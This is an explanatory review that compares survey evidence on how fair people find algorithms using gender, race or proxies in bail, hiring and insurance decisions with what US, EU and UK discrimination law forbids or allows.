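# Public judgments of fairness when algorithms use gender or race, compared with discrimination law

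## What discrimination law forbids and allows, and how perceived fairness is measured

Employers, lenders, insurers and courts use algorithms to help decide whom to interview, who gets a loan, what a policy costs and which defendants to release before trial. Most of these algorithms are statistical models fitted to records of past cases and used to predict something about a new person, such as whether she will repay a loan. The records often include sex or race, or details that correlate with them, such as a postcode. Discrimination law restricts how decision-makers may use this information but does not forbid every use. Researchers in computer science, law, psychology and economics have asked members of the public which uses they find fair. These studies measure perceived fairness, which is how fair people say or show they find a decision or procedure. People can perceive a decision as fair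 even when it is unfair or illegal.

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all prohibit an employer from screening applicants with an algorithm that uses sex as an input and gives women lower scores because men held most of the jobs in its training data. Most American states allow a car insurer to use sex in its pricing model and charge a young man more than a young woman with the same car and driving record, but the European Union and the United Kingdom prohibit this.

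The hiring and insurance algorithms both treat someone worse because of sex. A person who finds both unfair agrees with American law about hiring but disagrees with it about insurance. The research bears on whether public judgments follow the law or only coincide with it in some cases, and readers need to know what the law forbids and allows to interpret that research.

### What counts as discrimination

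A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The UK's Equality Act 2010 lists nine, among them race, sex, age and disability. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Much treatment that looks unfair isn't based on any listed attribute. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, give the example of a lender whose algorithm rejects an applicant for owning an Android phone instead of an iPhone. The phone is a rough sign of income but a poor guide to whether this applicant would repay. Neither income nor spending habits are protected attributes in the UK, so the refusal is not unlawful on that ground. The law also binds only certain people, such as employers, landlords, public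 bodies and sellers of goods and services, so people may still take religion into account when choosing friends.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The closest US term is disparate treatment, which differs mainly in the role of intent. In EU and UK law, motive is irrelevant. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so Mr James, who was 61, had to pay while his wife did not. The House of Lords found direct sex discrimination even though the council only wanted to help pensioners. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that US law requires either an intention to discriminate or an explicit classification by the protected attribute. The hiring algorithm above classifies explicitly, so it counts as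 direct discrimination in EU and UK law and as disparate treatment in US law. An algorithm that never receives applicants' sex but scores women lower because of other data is much harder to challenge as disparate treatment, unless someone chose those data for that purpose.

Direct discrimination is unlawful even when the attribute predicts something. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone treats people by their group's average because it seems informative, rather than out of dislike. Insurers do this routinely. Van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes describe in *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation* (2024) how an insurer assigns each customer to a risk pool, a group of customers with the same characteristics, and estimates the customer's future claims from the pool's past ones. In their example, Alice and Bob both drive light cars. Alice pays a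 low premium, but Bob is a senior and pays more because older drivers have more accidents on average, however well he drives. The car insurer from the opening does the same with sex instead of age.

In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer violated Title VII by making women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund. The department charged women more because they live longer on average and so collect a pension for longer. Although nobody disputed the life tables, the court reasoned that the statute protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man. American law bars employers from setting pension contributions by sex, but most states let insurers set car insurance prices by sex. Probably few survey respondents would draw the same distinction.

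Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The closest US term is disparate impact. The US Constitution prohibits only intentional discrimination, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), so disparate-impact claims are possible only under statutes that provide for them, such as Title VII.

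A claim starts with a comparison of outcomes. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines from 1978, an employer should expect questions if one group's pass rate on a test is less than 0.8 times another's. If 30% of men and 18% of women pass, the ratio is 0.6. The gap alone is not illegal. Under Title VII, the employer can answer that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the challenger can reply that another method would work as well with a smaller gap. EU and UK courts ask whether the challenged rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Weerts and colleagues imagine a ride-hailing company whose facial recognition software makes more errors for some populations. The company may keep using the software if it can persuade a court that nothing else would keep passengers safe.

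According to Sargeant and Magnusson, indirect discrimination in UK law is broader and easier to prove than disparate impact in US law. A British claimant does not have to show why a rule hurts a group, or that it hurts every member. Since 2024, someone outside the group can also sue if the rule puts them at the same disadvantage.

### Proxies

Sex and race can influence a model's predictions through proxies even when they are left out of the data. A proxy is a variable, such as postcode, that correlates with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Scholars use the term in different ways, as Tschantz found in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), but the ideas of capacity and use recur. Capacity is how accurately the variable predicts the protected attribute, and use is whether the variable affects the model's output. Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difference with a collection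 of face photographs. A computer could infer skin colour from the pictures, but an application that uses them does not necessarily use skin colour to anyone's disadvantage. In a linear model, the size of the variable's coefficient shows how much the model uses it. In a more complicated model, an auditor can change the variable's value and see whether the prediction changes.

Some scholars also require that the variable predict the outcome because of its tie to the protected attribute. Suppose women have fewer car accidents, and an insurer is barred from asking about sex and has no direct measure of careful driving. Its model may use part-time work to predict fewer claims, which works only because more part-time workers are women. A hiring model might instead score the vocabulary of application letters, which is correlated with education. If education also tends to weaken religious belief,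 the model will disadvantage believers, but it does not meet the scholars' condition because its accuracy does not depend on religion.

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, uses a hypothetical bank to show how to test whether a variable predicts an outcome only because it is a proxy for another variable. The bank predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, which together explain all the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, the explanatory power of the first two variables drops to zero, which shows that they predicted default only because they were proxies for divorce.

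European courts treat a few proxies as if they were the attribute itself. The EU Court of Justice held in *Dekker* that a decision made on grounds of pregnancy is a decision on grounds of sex. British courts look for an "exact correspondence" between the proxy and the attribute, such as the one between pension age and sex in Mr James's case. A blind algorithm, which does not receive the protected attribute as an input, can therefore still discriminate directly in Europe. An attribute-using algorithm, which does receive it, may be lawful in the UK if nobody fares worse as a result. Sargeant and Magnusson find no general British prohibition on knowing or considering the attribute, but they also find no official guidance on doing so in automated decisions. Writers on American law have mostly assumed that leaving the attribute out is both necessary and sufficient to avoid disparate treatment.

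### Two readings of equality law

The doctrine reflects a disagreement about what equality law is for. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, by Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, describes two readings of the Equal Protection Clause, the part of the US Constitution that obliges government to treat people equally. Under the anticlassification reading, it is wrong to sort people by group at all, while under the antisubordination reading, it is wrong to make a disadvantaged group's position worse. Racial segregation in schools was wrong under both readings, and so is the hiring algorithm that marks women down. The readings lead to different conclusions about the University of Michigan's former admissions system, which gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed a place. The system classified applicants by race, but it also arguably reduced disadvantage.

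The two readings can also lead to different conclusions about prediction. Risk tools that ignore sex overestimate how often female defendants will reoffend, so a judge who relies on one will probably detain more women than a judge whose tool takes sex into account. Something similar may happen with race. Where the police arrest Black people more readily, an arrest record is a weaker predictor of what a Black defendant will do next, and a race-blind tool can overstate his risk. Someone who objects to classification itself should still prefer the blind tool. On the other reading, using the attribute may be permissible or even necessary.

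Constitutional doctrine leans towards anticlassification but allows exceptions, more of them for sex than for race. A government policy that considers race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. One that considers sex must be substantially related to an important interest. These tests apply to public bodies, while private employers must comply with Title VII and insurers mostly with state law.

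### Uses that the law allows

The oldest exception concerns jobs. Title VII lets an employer insist on a particular sex, religion or national origin where the job genuinely requires it. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court let Alabama bar women from guard jobs involving close contact with inmates in its violent maximum-security prisons for men. Title VII has no such exception for race, but the EU and the UK allow occupational requirements for race as well as sex if they are proportionate. A common British example is a film role that calls for a Black actor.

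Insurance used to be an exception on both sides of the Atlantic. A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from using sex to set individual premiums and benefits, but let member states keep the practice where accurate statistics showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk. In 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck down this opt-out after a challenge by Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association. The court held that because the directive was based on men and women being in comparable situations, an exception with no end date worked against its purpose. New policies have had to be unisex since 21 December 2012. The UK changed its law to match and has kept the change after leaving the EU. Insurers may still price by engine size or mileage, even though men and women differ in both.

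In the US, each state decides whether car insurers may use a driver's sex. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts forbid it, and most states permit it. But a federal civil-rights law from 1866 bars race discrimination in contracts. In Europe, the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 and the Equality Act contain no exception that lets insurers use race.

The best-known criminal justice ruling on such algorithms is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis objected that his sentencing court had consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending, and that the tool took his sex into account. The judges held that this did not violate due process, because using sex served the nondiscriminatory purpose of making the predictions more accurate. They added that he had not shown that sex affected his sentence. They left open the main constitutional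 question, whether the practice violates the Equal Protection Clause, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. *Loomis* concerned sentencing, whereas many of the experiments on public opinion concern bail. The European Court of Human Rights requires very weighty reasons to justify a difference in treatment by sex, and it accepts practically no justification for a difference based on ethnic origin alone.

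Positive action covers measures that favour groups that have been at a disadvantage. An affirmative algorithm, which gives priority to members of such groups, would come under these rules. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) the US Supreme Court ruled against race-based university admissions. In Fagan's summary, the programmes lacked measurable objectives and a meaningful end point, involved stereotyping, and used race as a negative for some applicants. A university may still consider what an applicant says about how race affected her life, and may recruit by parental education or languages spoken, although these correlate with race. It may not choose such variables in order to sort by race, but it is unclear how a court would detect this. In October 2026 the justices took up a dispute over four selective middle schools in Maryland (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on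 race in middle school admissions*, 2026). Parents say that the district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to reduce the share of Asian American pupils. The lower courts dismissed the suit because those pupils' share of places is still higher than their share of applicants. The Supreme Court will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm before it can prove intent.

American employers have had more freedom to consider sex and race. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the promotion of a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75. The agency had promoted her under a plan that allowed it to consider sex. That ruling and an earlier one on race, *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), still stand. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, announced on 30 June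 2026 that it had rescinded its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026). The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory notes in *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action* that this did not make voluntary plans illegal, but that employers can no longer rely on the guidelines for legal protection. In the EU and the UK, an employer may prefer a candidate from an underrepresented group when two candidates are equally qualified, but the preference may not be automatic.

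A last use of gender or race is checking an algorithm for bias, since comparing error rates by race requires knowing people's race. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data for this purpose where strictly necessary, under conditions such as deleting the data afterwards. This permission covers only data processing and does not allow anyone to be treated worse. It matters mainly for race, because EU data protection law classes ethnic origin as sensitive but not sex. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission beyond high-risk systems.

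### The American order on disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It commits the federal government to eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directs agencies to make enforcement a low priority. In *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring quotes the order's reasoning that fear of liability for unequal outcomes all but forces businesses to take race into account. This argument uses the anticlassification reading of discrimination law to oppose the law's second branch, disparate impact.

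Federal agencies then cut back their disparate-impact enforcement. According to Lexology Pro's timeline in *Uncertain future of disparate impact*, the EEOC closed its pending disparate-impact charges on 30 September 2025, and in December the Justice Department issued a rule that focuses its enforcement against recipients of federal funds on intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, arguing that they exceed its powers, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

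The most ambitious step came on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) argued that disparate-impact liability properly covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the office presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. Under this standard, very few unintended disparities caused by algorithms would count as discrimination.

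But Congress did not write this standard, and courts do not have to apply it. The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a statute nor a judgment, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private claims and claims under state law remain available, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In October 2026 the EEOC withdrew its guidance on criminal records in hiring. It also sent the White House a plan to rescind its selection guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda listed final action for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, though the National Law Review noted that no final rule had yet appeared.

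Title VII still forbids a gender-blind hiring algorithm that rejects far more women than men without good reason. A rejected applicant can still sue, but the federal agency that would once have taken up her case no longer will.

The table sets out the main uses. "Unlawful" refers to treating someone worse because of the attribute, and leaves enforcement aside.

| Use | Attribute | United States | EU and UK | Source |
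|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Sex | Unlawful, except for occupational requirements | Unlawful, except for occupational requirements | Title VII; Equality Act; Sargeant and Magnusson |
| Hiring | Race | Unlawful, with no occupational exception | Unlawful, except for occupational requirements | Title VII; Equality Act; Race Equality Directive |
| Car insurance | Sex | Lawful in most states | Unlawful for new policies since 21 December 2012 | State law; *Test-Achats*; Sargeant and Magnusson |
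| Car insurance | Race | Unlawful | Unlawful | 1866 civil-rights law; Race Equality Directive; Equality Act |
| Bail and sentencing risk tools | Sex | Unsettled; allowed in *Loomis* on due-process grounds | Needs very weighty reasons | Nyarko and colleagues; European Court of Human Rights |
| Bail and sentencing risk tools | Race | Needs a compelling interest and narrow tailoring | Practically never justifiable | Nyarko and colleagues; European Court of Human Rights |
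| Positive action in jobs | Sex, race | Lawful within *Weber* and *Johnson* | Lawful between equally qualified candidates | J. J. Keller; Equality Act; EU case law |
| Positive action in US university admissions | Race | Unlawful since 2023 | Not applicable | Fagan |

### Measuring perceived fairness against the law

A practice can be lawful or unlawful, and a person can judge it fair or unfair, so there are four combinations. The judgments in this second table are hypothetical.

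| | Judged fair | Judged unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Casting a Black actor in a Black role in Britain | Charging young men more for car insurance in most US states |
| Unlawful | Charging young men more for car insurance in France | Marking down women who apply for a job |

Car insurance appears twice because American and European law differ on whether premiums may depend on sex. If Americans and Europeans judge such premiums the same way, one of the two publics must disagree with its own law. Dutch researchers have asked the public related questions about insurance.

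Researchers measure these judgments in several ways, most commonly with a rating scale that runs from, say, "very unfair" to "very fair". They often use the scale in a vignette experiment, where people judge short written scenarios whose details vary at random, so that a difference in average ratings can be attributed to the detail that changed. Ratings are easy to collect and let respondents call every practice unfair, or none. They also depend heavily on what information the question includes. Nyarko and colleagues cite a survey in which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 100 online workers about tools that predict the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Only 21% thought it fair to use race, but 42% did when asked to suppose that race made the predictions more accurate, so it is hard to say which figure represents the public's view.

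In a forced-choice question, respondents cannot reject every option. Harrison and colleagues, for example, had respondents choose between an algorithm that uses race and produces equal outcomes for the groups and one that ignores race and produces unequal outcomes. Such a question can show priorities that a rating can hide, and the choice resembles the dispute between the two readings of equality law. It does not show whether respondents find the chosen algorithm acceptable, since they may pick the less bad of two they dislike.

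A third kind of study uses real money. Participants learn how another person treated workers or applicants and can then deduct part of that person's pay. In some designs, making the deduction also costs the participant money. These stakes make participants less likely to just give the respectable answer. But the amounts are small, and a deduction could reflect either anger at a bad result or a judgment that the procedure was wrong.

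On any of these measures, a respondent can agree with the law by coincidence. Suppose a study has ten scenarios, eight of them unlawful. A respondent who dislikes all use of sex and race, and answers "unfair" every time, agrees with the law in 80% of cases without making any legal distinctions. Only the two lawful scenarios could reveal this, so a study that leaves out lawful uses cannot detect it. Two people can also give identical ratings for different reasons. One may reject the hiring algorithm because it classifies by sex, the other because it disadvantages women. Their ratings will differ when a scenario has women benefiting from the classification.

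A better test changes one legally relevant fact and keeps the rest the same. For indirect discrimination, that fact is whether the employer's practice is justified. People who agree with the law should object less to unequal pass rates on a hiring test when the test is necessary for the job. If a scenario mentions the unequal rates but not whether the test is necessary, responses to it cannot be judged legally right or wrong. The reverse test changes a fact the law ignores, such as motive in direct discrimination in Britain. British respondents who excuse a well-meaning employer depart from their own law and move closer to the American emphasis on intent.

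Even if a match between public judgments and the law survives such tests, it doesn't show which influenced the other. People may have learned their sense of fairness from decades of equality law, and legislators may have written the law to suit what voters already thought. The law also changes over time. American respondents who disapproved of unintended disparities in 2020 agreed with both Title VII and the agency that enforced it. If they hold the same view in late 2026, they still agree with the statute but no longer with the agency.

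## Surveys that ask which characteristics an algorithm may use

The most direct way to learn which data people would let an algorithm use is to ask them about each item on a list. Surveys are also the most common method in research on attitudes to AI. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 publications and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while 12.4% used survey experiments. Researchers have asked people to rate individual characteristics, including sex or race, for use in bail decisions in the United States and insurance premiums in the Netherlands.

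### Why people object to a piece of information

In 2016, Nina Grgić-Hlača, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, and several colleagues began surveying Americans about risk scores. Their example was COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case. The COMPAS questionnaire covers unpaid bills, school grades and friends who have been arrested, as well as the defendant's criminal record.

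Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, tried to explain why people accept some of these questions and reject others. They proposed that a person judges eight properties of a feature, meaning a kind of information that a tool takes as input, and then weighs them to decide whether using the feature is fair. They took several of the properties from law and philosophy. For example, courts admit only relevant and reliable evidence, and luck egalitarians hold that people should answer for their choices but not for circumstances they did not choose.

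In autumn 2017 the team surveyed 576 Americans. Of these, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 380 came from a panel that roughly matched the US census. All read that judges in Broward County, Florida, had started using a computer program to help decide whom to release on bail. They then rated ten features from COMPAS on seven-point scales, for fairness and for each of the eight properties.

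Nearly all the Mechanical Turk workers accepted the use of the current charge (95%) and the defendant's own criminal history (94%). Only 30% accepted the safety of the defendant's neighbourhood, and 21% accepted education and behaviour at school. Most workers rejected five of the ten features, although none of the five is a protected attribute.

The researchers then trained a statistical model on half of the answers to predict whether a person would call a feature fair, based on that person's ratings of its properties. On the other half, the model was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the panel. Guessing "fair" every time would have been right for about 57% of the workers' answers, so the property ratings help a lot in predicting fairness judgments. A second analysis estimated how much each property mattered.

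| Property | What respondents rated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The information is relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| Causes the outcome | It can cause the defendant to breach bail | 1.29 |
| Reliability | Someone can assess it reliably | 1.27 |
| Volition | A person can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| Caused by group membership | Belonging to a legally protected group can cause it | 1.03 (not significant) |
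| Privacy | It is private | 0.95 |
| Causes disparity | Using it can harm legally protected groups | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Causes a vicious cycle | Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people who rated a feature higher on that property were more likely to call its use fair. If a respondent who was equally likely to say "fair" or "unfair" had rated the feature one point more relevant, the odds of "fair" would be 2.47 to 1, a probability of about 71%. If she had instead rated it one point higher on volition, the probability would be only about 54%.

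The two properties without a significant effect are the ones closest to the law on indirect discrimination and proxies. Respondents who believed a feature had these properties were no less likely to call it fair. They also disagreed more about these two properties than about the others, which suggests many were guessing. The ten features did not include race or gender, so the study cannot show whether people judge those by relevance too.

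The direction of influence is also uncertain, since someone who dislikes a feature may call it irrelevant to justify the dislike. The researchers checked part of this by having a separate group rate the properties without being asked about fairness. Its ratings were very similar, so asking about fairness did not distort the answers much. People may still have disliked a feature before anyone asked them about fairness.

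### Race and gender in risk scores

The 2016 survey did include race and gender. For *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues showed 100 American Mechanical Turk workers nine pieces of information about an offender. According to the questionnaire's introduction, on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, a tool would use such information to classify offenders as high, medium or low risk. For each item, the workers said whether using it was fair, whether it was fair if it made the estimate more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made Black people more likely than white people to be rated high risk. The table gives the share who answered "fair" for six of the nine items.

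| Information | No effect mentioned | If more accurate | If it increases racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of the arrest charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Number of juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

A gain in accuracy doubled approval of using race and raised approval of using gender by 29 points, the largest change for any item. The Wisconsin court gave accuracy as its reason for allowing COMPAS to use sex, and about half of these respondents would apparently accept that reason. Fewer would accept it for race, and American constitutional law is also stricter about race than about sex. But with only 100 respondents, the margin of error on a figure such as 55% is about ten points either way, so it is unclear whether a majority of such workers would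 accept the use of gender even if it improved accuracy.

The last column qualifies the 2018 finding that beliefs about disparity do not predict fairness judgments. When respondents were told that a feature would increase racial disparity, approval of using the arrest charge fell from 86% to 71%, so most still accepted it. In the 2018 survey, respondents had to work out for themselves which features would increase disparity. People may well object to disparities they are told about but fail to spot them on their own. No question combined a racial disparity with a gain in accuracy, so the survey didn't test whether a good justification would have persuaded those who objected.

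In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2018 and asked similar questions about a tool that predicts whether a person stopped by New York police is carrying an illegal weapon, with 200 workers answering about each tool. For both tools, respondents rated sex and race among the least fair inputs. They were more willing to let the police tool use a person's match with a suspect's description, even though people cannot choose what they look like. Relevance seems to have mattered more to respondents than whether people can choose the characteristic, as it did in the model with eight properties.

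Very conservative workers rated the features as fairer than very liberal ones did, and news of a racial disparity lowered the liberals' ratings more. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2022) followed this up with a survey of 329 Americans in December 2021. Respondents rated the fairness of using eight features in bail decisions on a seven-point scale. Each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative" on a five-step scale went with an average rating 0.24 points higher, or about one point between the extremes. The survey found a significant link between politics and the ratings of every feature, including race, except gender, for which it found no significant link.

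Liberals and conservatives still put the features in almost the same order, with criminal history and current charges at the top and age, gender and race at the bottom. They disagreed more about how much information a tool may use than about which information is least acceptable.

Personal experience was associated with ratings on fewer questions. People who had attended a bail hearing, about 15% of the sample, rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points less fair than others did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points less fair. Having served on a jury or worked in law was not detectably associated with ratings, but few respondents had worked in law, and the survey could have missed a moderate effect. Men rated the use of race about a quarter of a point fairer than other respondents did. These are correlations, and the sample was younger, better educated and more liberal than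 the country as a whole.

All these surveys concern criminal justice. According to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, Albach and Wright (2021) asked similar questions about six kinds of decision, including bail, loans and insurance rates, and found that people's judgments were mostly consistent across them. If that holds for sex, American opinion differs from American law, which forbids lenders from using an applicant's sex but in most states allows car insurers to use it.

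### The Dutch insurance survey

*Discrimination and AI in Insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, October 2025) reports a survey of what people think when insurers base premiums on new correlations that an algorithm has found in their data, or on a customer's monitored behaviour. Some of these correlations are odd. In 2015, for example, a Dutch consumer organisation reported that some car insurers charged people more if their house number included a letter, such as 10A.

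The team recruited adults through a commercial panel and paid each €0.75 for a questionnaire that took about eight minutes. Of the 1,102 people who finished it, the researchers excluded 96 who took less than four minutes and six who failed both attention checks. One more person withdrew, which left 999. The sample was a reasonable cross-section of the Dutch population but not fully representative, because it included too many people with a mid-level education and too few with a low level of education.

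Respondents first read that a car insurer predicts each customer's claims from information such as age, address and type of car. They then saw one-sentence examples, such as an insurer that sets the premium by postcode. For each example, they rated how much they agreed, from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), that the practice was fair and that it was acceptable. They also rated whether it was logical and whether it let the policyholder influence the premium.

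On average, respondents rated only two of 14 practices as fair (above the neutral score of 3): using a device that tracks how the customer drives (3.30) and using the price of the car (3.17). The article's text lists the car's top speed instead of its price, but top speed scored 2.30 in the chart and the appendix. A life insurance discount for walking more than 10,000 steps a day scored 2.07, so respondents did not approve of every premium that depends on behaviour. The researchers suggest that some respondents may have thought of people whose legs hurt or who exercise in ways a step counter does not register.

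Perceived fairness was strongly correlated with perceived logic, which accounted for 84% of the variation in fairness ratings (R² = .84). For perceived influence, the figure was 54%. The regressions appear to use one average per respondent, so they mainly show that people who find insurers' methods logical in general also find them fair in general. But the pattern also holds across practices. In the appendix to Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, the average logic and fairness scores are within 0.3 points of each other for each of the 14 practices.

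Such a close match has two possible explanations. People may disapprove of a practice because they see no connection between, say, a house number and an accident. Or they may use both "logical" and "fair" simply to express approval, especially when they answer dozens of short questions in eight minutes. The ratings of influence give some reason to suspect the second explanation. Respondents gave age a higher score for influence (2.35) than postcode (2.16) or the colour of the car (2.22), even though nobody can change their age and a buyer can choose a car's colour.

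### Fairness scores and legal status

The next table gives averages from the appendix to Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues' study, and all five rows concern car insurance premiums. The last column adds whether EU law allows each practice, since the study did not sort its results that way.

| Basis for the premium | Fairness | Logic | Influence | Legal status in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.76 | 2.98 | 2.35 | Protected attribute, but lawful: EU legislation on age discrimination covers employment and not insurance |
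| Postcode | 2.14 | 2.26 | 2.16 | Not protected; lawful unless it amounts to indirect discrimination |
| Gender | 1.73 | 1.77 | 1.80 | Protected attribute; unlawful since *Test-Achats* |
| House number with a letter | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.76 | Not protected; lawful unless it amounts to indirect discrimination |
| Odd or even house number | 1.45 | 1.37 | 1.66 | Not protected; lawful unless it amounts to indirect discrimination |

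Gender scored lower than age and postcode but higher than both kinds of house number, and its differences from the house numbers are larger than sampling error would explain. Car colour, which is not in the table, also scored slightly lower than gender, at 1.62. If perceived fairness followed the law, gender would have scored lowest, clearly below the lawful characteristics.

The Dutch public rejects the use of gender to set premiums, as does Dutch law. Respondents rated its fairness 1.73 on average, on a scale that starts at 1, which is possible only if at least 63% of them disagreed that the practice was fair. But they also gave the four lawful characteristics average ratings below 3, so their judgments match the law on only one of the five characteristics, and the match on gender may be a coincidence.

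The order in the table does match the scores for logic and influence. This fits the American finding that relevance matters most. It also explains why age is rated so much better than a house number, even though only age is a protected attribute. Most people can think of a reason why very young or very old drivers might have more accidents. The questionnaire may also have improved age's rating a little, because its introduction mentioned age, but not gender, among the data the insurer already uses.

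The law could still have shaped the answer on gender. People may find the practice illogical because they no longer come across it. A survey with the same questions from before the ban, or from the American states that still allow the practice, would help to settle this.

One pair of questions describes something close to indirect discrimination. Respondents read about a life insurer that charges more in poorer neighbourhoods because poorer people die earlier, and gave it 2.19 for fairness. The question was based on Dazure, an insurer that set life insurance premiums by postcode and on which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued advice in 2014. A second version added that people with a migration background are poorer on average and would therefore pay more. Mentioning this effect on a group that the law may protect lowered the score by only a fifth of a point, to 1.99. Respondents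 already considered the practice unfair because of its effect on poorer people.

Neither wealth nor occupation is a protected attribute in EU equality law, but respondents disapproved of insurers that accept only one group of customers, whichever group it was. Scores for the 11 groups, from estate agents to unemployed people, ranged from 1.78 to 1.88, almost as low as the score for gender. A policy for family doctors scored 1.85, although Dutch insurers have long sold policies for doctors only, apparently without much public protest.

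### What respondents were not told

None of these surveys asked people to judge a whole decision with its consequences. The Dutch introduction did not mention whether men or women have more accidents, who would pay more if the insurer used gender, or how much more. It also did not mention that EU law forbids the practice. The American respondents in 2016 got one hypothetical effect at a time, and nobody told them that leaving gender out could harm women. Such information can change people's answers. Nyarko and colleagues found that support for using race and gender rose substantially after people read a short passage about the possible effects of leaving them out.

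Some respondents bring up the law on their own. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, showed 58 people from various countries the data an algorithm had used to refuse someone a loan. Most participants who commented on the data found gender the least appropriate item, and one called its use "borderline illegal". Some participants also learned that gender mattered least to the algorithm, and one of them approved of the ranking partly for that reason. The others who objected to gender may have done so because they thought its use was illegal, irrelevant, or both. These reasons can't be told apart from a fairness score, so a study would have to ask people what they believe the law to be.

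### How much weight policy should give to surveys

Designers could use public ratings directly when building an algorithm. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed in 2016 to score a tool by the share of people who consider every one of its inputs fair. If 21% accept race, no tool that uses race can score above 21%. They built a tool for each of the 512 possible combinations of their nine inputs and tested them on records of real defendants from Broward County. The most accurate tool was right 68% of the time, but only 12% of respondents accepted all its inputs. Using only the number of prior offences lowered accuracy to 63% but raised acceptance to 95%.

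Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found in 2018 that tools with widely accepted inputs tended to have similar error rates for white and non-white people. They warn that this need not hold elsewhere. In their data, the inputs that people accepted had little correlation with race. Where an accepted input does correlate with race, a tool can satisfy the public and still produce the disparities that indirect discrimination law addresses. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also do not claim that Mechanical Turk workers are the right people to ask.

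Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues want policymakers to give surveys some attention, after checking the quality of the data. But they argue that lawmakers should not ban every practice that people dislike. Many people dislike taxes, for example, but the state needs the money. They also don't think that majority approval always makes a practice morally fine. They point out that their respondents did not say that any practice should be illegal, and that someone who calls a step-counter discount unacceptable might still buy the insurance because it is cheaper.

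In 2016, only 26% of American respondents accepted an algorithm using gender, but 55% did if it improved accuracy. A legislature that banned whatever most people consider unfair would have banned the use of gender based on the first figure and allowed it based on the second. The result also depends on who answers. Very liberal and very conservative respondents differ by about one point on a seven-point scale. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that bodies that oversee algorithms should include people with different political views and people with direct experience of the decision.

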